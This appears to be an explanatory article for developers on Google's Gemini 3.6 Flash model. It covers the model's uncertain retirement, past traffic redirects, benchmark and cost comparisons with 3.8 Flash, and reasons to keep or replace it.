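Google has not announced a shutdown date for 3.6 Flash on the Gemini API, where the model has already outlasted its successor, 3.7 Flash. On 8 October, Google began redirecting requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash and requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Google may have kept 3.6 Flash available because it needs the model to answer the old 3.5 Flash traffic.

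Google has not announced a retirement date for 3.6 Flash, but that doesn't mean the model will be available for long. At the launch of 3.8 Flash, Google said 3.7 Flash remained fully supported, then redirected that model's traffic 36 days later. Gemini 2.5 Pro users had about a month's notice before Google moved them to 3.8 Flash on 1 December. That same day, Google gave Argon users two weeks' notice that their requests will go to Carbon from 15 December, and warned that Carbon may use more thinking tokens and take longer. Developers using 3.6 Flash should expect a few weeks' notice at best before Google sends requests made under that name to a different model, which may cost them more.

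### Reasons to keep using it

There is little reason to choose 3.6 Flash for new projects, because 3.8 Flash costs the same per token and did better on every test for which Google has published comparable scores. Outside coding, 3.8 Flash scored 59.0% on OSWorld-2.0, the harder computer-use test, compared with 33.8% for 3.6 Flash. On long professional PDFs, it scored 35.0%, compared with 22.0% for 3.6 Flash.

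There is less reason to switch to 3.8 Flash when an application already works well on 3.6 Flash. Suppose a company uses 3.6 Flash to sort invoices, has tested it on thousands of them and gets 99% right. 3.8 Flash is better at long coding tasks, but it could raise that accuracy by at most one percentage point, and switching would mean repeating the tests. It could also take steps that the job doesn't need. If the company wants to save money, 3.5 Flash-Lite and Luna are better models to try first, because 3.8 Flash is no cheaper per token.

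A smaller reason to stay on 3.6 Flash is its minimal thinking level, which 3.8 Flash lacks. An application that currently uses no thinking tokens would have to pay for some after switching. In Ezz's test, 3.8 Flash at the low level used about 250 thinking tokens per task, which adds roughly $950 per million requests at the introductory price and $1,900 from January. That cost matters only for applications with very heavy traffic. The extra delay before each answer may matter more, for example in a chat window.

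Teams that stay on 3.6 Flash for any of these reasons should also run their own tasks on 3.8 Flash and Hydrogen now and save the results from all three. Once Google redirects `gemini-3.6-flash`, they won't be able to rerun the old model to check whether the switch caused a new problem.
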